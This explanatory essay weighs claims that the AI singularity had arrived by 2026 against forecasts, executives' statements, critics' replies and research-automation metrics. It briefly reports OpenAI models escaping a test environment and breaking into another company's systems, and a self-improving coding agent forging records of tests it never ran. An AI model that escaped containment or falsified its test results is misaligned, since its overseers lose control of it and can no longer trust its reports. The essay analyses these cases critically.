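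Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

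He includes his own misses, such as his August 2025 forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The largest error he found was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, about 28 years ahead of that date.

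Part of the explanation is arithmetical. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Suppose a score starts at 2 percent and doubles every six months. Someone who sees it reach 4 percent and expects two more points every six months will predict 12 percent after two and a half years, but the true figure will be 64 percent. Kurzweil has accused other forecasters of this mistake for decades, and in this case his criticism was correct.

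But Todd's results mostly cover tests and revenue over a short period. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or total output by now. The results also don't support the older long-range forecasts. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and the volunteers who rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 found most of them false. Enthusiasts looking decades ahead have tended to predict advances too early, while specialists looking a year or two ahead have recently predicted them too late, so no single correction applies to every forecast.

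Todd scores other people's dates in this comparison and doesn't offer one for dominance. The Superhuman AI Researcher also falls short of dominance because it concerns only one occupation. A company could reach it while people did nearly all the world's other work. It matters to the singularity because machines would then be in charge of designing their successors, which could start an intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues still use the word "singularity" for one version of that explosion, a "software-only singularity", in which better software keeps speeding up AI progress without needing more chips.

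Their other November milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, comes closer. It is AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and their estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. This is dominance in performance. The forecast is for much sooner than the surveys', and the standard is higher, because machines have to beat the best experts and not just ordinary workers. The milestone doesn't require machines to exceed people in total computing, let alone by a billionfold, and it could arrive while people still owned the machines and could switch them off. Of these forecasts, only Kurzweil's, for the 2030s, gives a date for when nonbiological intelligence itself will predominate, and he counts the machines as part of us.

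## Judging the claim that the singularity has already arrived

Sam Altman has given three different accounts of how close humanity is to the singularity. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon. In July 2026 he said it was in the singularity, and less than five months later, in December 2026, he said it was on the eve of the singularity. The last two statements contradict each other if he meant the same thing by "singularity" both times.

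### The statements in context

In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that people were close to building digital superintelligence. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, explains "takeoff" as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Altman meant that researchers were using AI to do AI research faster, not that an AI system was rewriting itself without help. He called this use of AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

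Altman wrote in the essay that the singularity happens "bit by bit", as people get used to each new ability and start wanting the next one. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 supports the 2026 prediction.

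Morse interviewed Sam Altman about how to start a startup in *Sam Altman* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on July 25. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he added that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about, not very seriously, at the lunch table. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

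The remark about the eve of the singularity comes from an a16z podcast episode released on December 6. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) reports that Altman expected upcoming models to invent things people had thought impossible, given enough computing power and some kind of feedback loop. Altman wasn't very confident that "we push the button on full RSI [recursive self-improvement] and nothing goes wrong", so he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go.

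### Looking for one definition

The black hole metaphor can reconcile the statements of June 2025 and December 2026, since anything falling in crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity at the center. Humanity could have been past the horizon in 2025 and on the eve of the singularity in 2026. The July remark doesn't fit, because it puts humanity at the center already.

AI became more capable between July and December, so new evidence can't explain why Altman went from "in" to "on the eve of". Either he changed what he meant by "singularity" or he spoke loosely at least once. The "like" in his July remark suggests he may not have chosen his words very carefully.

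All three statements would be true if the singularity were defined as the whole climb of an exponential curve. In his essay, Altman compares progress to such a curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. A person anywhere on it has passed some of the climb, is in the middle of it, and has the most dramatic part still to come. But as Walsh's argument about exponential curves implies, this would be just as true in 1990 or 2050, so the definition can't support an announcement that something has just happened.

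It seems more likely that Altman used two definitions. In July he apparently meant that AI had begun to do what he and his colleagues once only joked about. In December he described full recursive self-improvement as not yet started. He also wanted to limit how intelligent models become relative to people, so that people can still understand what is happening and "make good predictions about the future". By that definition, the singularity would be the point at which people lose this ability, and it would still lie ahead.

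Altman's call for limits on self-improvement also counts against interpreting the "event horizon" as a point of no return. Such limits are worth having only if people can still slow self-improvement down or stop it. If he believes they can, he doesn't think humanity has passed such a point, or at least not one that settles how the process ends.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points to a further problem with the gradual version. If the transformation begins while daily life still looks normal, supporters of this version can treat each new ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. They would need to say in advance what they would expect to see if it had not arrived.

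### What other executives said

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, said at a company conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". The phrase is more cautious than Altman's in July, because it places the singularity in the future. It is also hard to test, because it could apply whether the singularity was one year away or thirty.

Elon Musk has been less cautious. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that he had made the same claim as Altman since January 2026 and repeated it in the summer: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." The first sentence is true but only weakly supports the second, because excelling at many things isn't superintelligence. Musk also said in January that machines would not overtake humanity as a whole until 2030 or 2031, so he must be using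 "the Singularity" to mean something that comes earlier.

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of the singularity and of AI gaining consciousness speculative and "made up". But none of the main definitions of the singularity requires a machine to be conscious, so doubts about machine consciousness aren't evidence against an intelligence explosion.

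Commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't predict very well who will use the word "singularity". Altman's company sells AI models and benefits if customers and investors believe that something historic is under way. Nvidia benefits from the same belief, yet Huang dismissed the claim that the singularity has arrived. Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, also sells models, but according to Axios he prefers to talk about "the AI exponential", even though Anthropic expects that AI could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

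### The replies

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman within a week, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They take their definition from Vinge's 1993 essay, which they summarize as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence and beginning to improve itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. They argue that current systems do neither, because a trained model can't change itself, and because it makes no sense to say that machines have surpassed people when "there is no single ladder" that both are climbing.

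Their version of Vinge's singularity is narrower than the original, which didn't require the superhuman intelligence to be purely a machine. Hoque stays closer to Vinge's text in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, and writes that the singularity begins when technology creates an intelligence greater than our own. On that reading, a machine that surpassed people would begin the singularity even if it hadn't started to improve itself.

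The ladder argument proves less than it seems to. Riemer and Peter are right that no single score captures both a person's abilities and a machine's. But if one pupil gets higher marks than another in every subject, we can tell who did better without combining the marks. Machines could likewise surpass people by being better at everything people do. AI has not done so yet. Riemer and Peter observe that it greatly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. This observation supports their verdict better than the claim that the comparison is meaningless does, because a meaningless comparison couldn't show that machines fall short either.

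Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, used a different test. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI system would be only part of a singularity, and that the system would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. In the incident before Altman's remark, the models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

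Jackson's test is reasonable for judging whether machines have taken control, but it is too strict for judging whether an intelligence explosion has begun. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, but a docile machine with no goals of its own could still start an explosion if its owners told it to design a better machine.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, gave the broadest reply. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complains that none of the executives defined the term, then tries several definitions himself. He finds that people can still switch the machines off, haven't merged with computers, and can still see some way into the future. He also doesn't think anyone has built Good's ultraintelligent machine. For a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus had used ten tasks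 that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, current AI could do at most two.

This is a better method than arguing about the word, though his evidence is uneven. He notes that some companies have resumed hiring after announcing that AI would replace staff. That is evidence about the share of work machines do, but it has little bearing on whether AI is speeding up AI research inside a few laboratories. His count of two out of ten also predates the autumn's mathematical results. He thinks a singularity is unlikely this decade, and traces claims like Musk's back to 2017. If Musk was already saying something similar then, the events of 2026 can't be Musk's main reason for believing it.

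van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reports that two South African experts agreed on the test to apply but disagreed about the result. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* uses a less demanding test, describing the singularity as the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results. The Technion expert thinks Altman may be right.

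### Does a fixed model rule out self-improvement?

Riemer and Peter's most concrete argument is that companies freeze a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, when training ends. The model can then work on a problem for hours without changing at all. Making it more intelligent takes another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of energy.

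All this is true of how companies generally use their models, but a self-improvement loop doesn't require a model to change its own weights. Good's machine designs better machines, so the improvement is in its successor. A chip's circuits are also fixed when it leaves the factory, yet engineers have used each generation of chips to design the next. Similarly, a frozen model can write code, generate training data and run experiments for the model that will replace it.

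A system can improve even while its language model stays unchanged. Kahn describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI built in 2025. It is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and test software. The agent looked at records of its own performance, proposed one change to its own code, made the change and took the test again. The researchers kept an archive of working versions, including some that scored worse than the versions they came from, so that the agent could return to an older version and change it in a different way.

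After 80 generations, the agent's score on one coding test had risen from 20 to 50 percent, and on another from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Many of its improvements still worked when the researchers replaced the underlying model. This is real self-improvement, but of the tools and procedures around the model. The first score rose by a factor of 2.5, an average of about 1.2 percent per generation, and neither score can go above 100 percent. The agent also sometimes forged records of tests it hadn't run, so people had to check whether an improvement was genuine.

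Frozen weights matter more for the speed of the loop. If a model could learn permanently from each day's work, its improvements could build on one another daily, but with frozen weights most improvements have to wait for the next training run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says current AI lacks continual learning. He compares it to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

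Riemer and Peter also argue that people start every training run and engineering project, though they accept that AI helps to improve AI systems. Axios makes the similar point that people still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

How much this matters depends on how long the loop spends waiting for people. If people account for 5 percent of the time needed to produce a better model, the loop is nearly automatic. If they account for 80 percent, any intelligence explosion has barely begun. A person could start the process in either case, so knowing that someone did doesn't show how automated the loop is.

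### Measuring the loop at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the research tasks that its staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

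Suppose each task takes a person three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. Without agents, a hundred tasks would take 300 hours. With October's agents, the staff spend 50 hours handing over and checking, then 162 hours doing the 54 tasks that the agents failed. The total is 212 hours, so the work goes about 1.4 times as fast. At March's success rate, the total is 281 hours, so the work goes only about 7 percent faster than without agents.

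In this example, doubling the success rate turns a negligible benefit into a substantial one. Anyone who judged the technology by its usefulness in March would have badly underestimated it by October. But even if agents completed every task, the half hour of human attention each task needs would limit the speedup to a factor of six. A larger speedup would require people to check less, or to trust other machines to check for them.

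The 46 percent is the agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers handed over, not the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably choose ones they expect an agent to manage. If they handed over half of all their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete 23 percent of the total. The figure also leaves out longer projects and the work of deciding which questions are worth asking. If failures were independent, a project that needed ten such tasks to all succeed without help would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts.

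OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. This shows how seriously the company takes these tools, but it measures how much AI the researchers use, not what their research produces. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target is 20 months after Altman said that humanity was in the singularity, so the company itself doesn't think it has fully automated AI research.

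Investors seem to agree that self-improving AI has not yet been built, though they seem to expect it will be. Axios describes new companies that are raising money to build it, among them Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Measuring how long a task AI can handle

METR's time horizon measures something broader than one company's research. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. A 27-hour time horizon therefore refers to the person's working time, and the model might finish such a task in one hour or fail in ten minutes.

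In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. That increase over 20 months is almost five doublings, or one about every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than METR's current estimate, but the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

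The best evidence of acceleration here is that the doubling time has fallen. METR put it at about seven months when it first published such a trend, in March 2025, and it roughly halved in under two years. A self-improvement loop would produce such a fall. But METR's trend doesn't separate that cause from the large increase in companies' chip purchases in those years, which could shorten the doubling time without any feedback from AI to AI research.

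METR finds that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. A likely reason for the difference is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. A researcher's task may depend on unfamiliar code, on what colleagues tried last month, or on judging whether a result is interesting. If so, AI's time horizon on real research is about seven to 13 times shorter than on METR's tests. At 3.6 months per doubling, closing that gap would take roughly ten to 13 months if performance on real research improves just as quickly.

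### Forecasts and the economy

Neither measurement tests whether prediction has failed. In December Altman said he had no strong intuition about how quickly much smarter models would make discoveries and couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. But in the same interview he predicted that society would become much richer and that the common cold would disappear. Forecasters have recently made large errors, but Todd found that most were in the same direction, and people can correct for a consistent bias. Beyond a true prediction horizon, errors would fall in both directions and no correction would help.

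Altman also said that GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, might fall while people's lives improved, because AI makes things cheaper. If so, tests that look for faster economic growth could miss the singularity. Statisticians reduce this problem by adjusting GDP for changes in prices. If bread costs half as much and people buy the same number of loaves, the adjusted figure doesn't fall. Official figures still miss some improvements, such as a free service that replaces a paid one or a cure that works better than the old treatment. But they should show a rise in output as dramatic as the one most accounts of the singularity describe.

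### The verdict under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the evidence available in early December 2026. The first row uses the weak meaning that best fits Altman's essay and his July remark.

| Definition | Evidence needed | Evidence at hand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has begun to speed up AI research | Researchers get more done with AI than without it | OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff hand them | Arrived, but this is a low threshold |
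| Accelerating change | Doubling times shrink even when spending is constant, and the wider economy speeds up | METR's doubling time has roughly halved while spending rose, with no large effect on total output | Faster progress in software tasks, but the cause is unclear and the economy hasn't followed |
| Intelligence explosion | AI designs its successors with little human help, and the gains don't shrink | People still choose goals and check results, and OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is 2028 | Not arrived, though an early stage is possible |
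| Superintelligence | AI greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains | AI has proved famous conjectures, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index falls short on 59 percent of projects | Not arrived |
| Prediction horizon | Careful forecasts do no better than guesses | Recent errors are large but mostly in one direction | Not arrived |
| Merger of people and machines | Direct links to machines supply most of people's thinking | No such links are in ordinary use | Not arrived |
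| Dominance in computation | AI chips have more capacity than all human brains | About nine tenths of parity on the lowest brain estimate, and about 1 percent on the middle one | Probably not arrived |
| Dominance in control | People can no longer overrule the machines or switch them off | Companies still own the machines and can shut them down | Not arrived |
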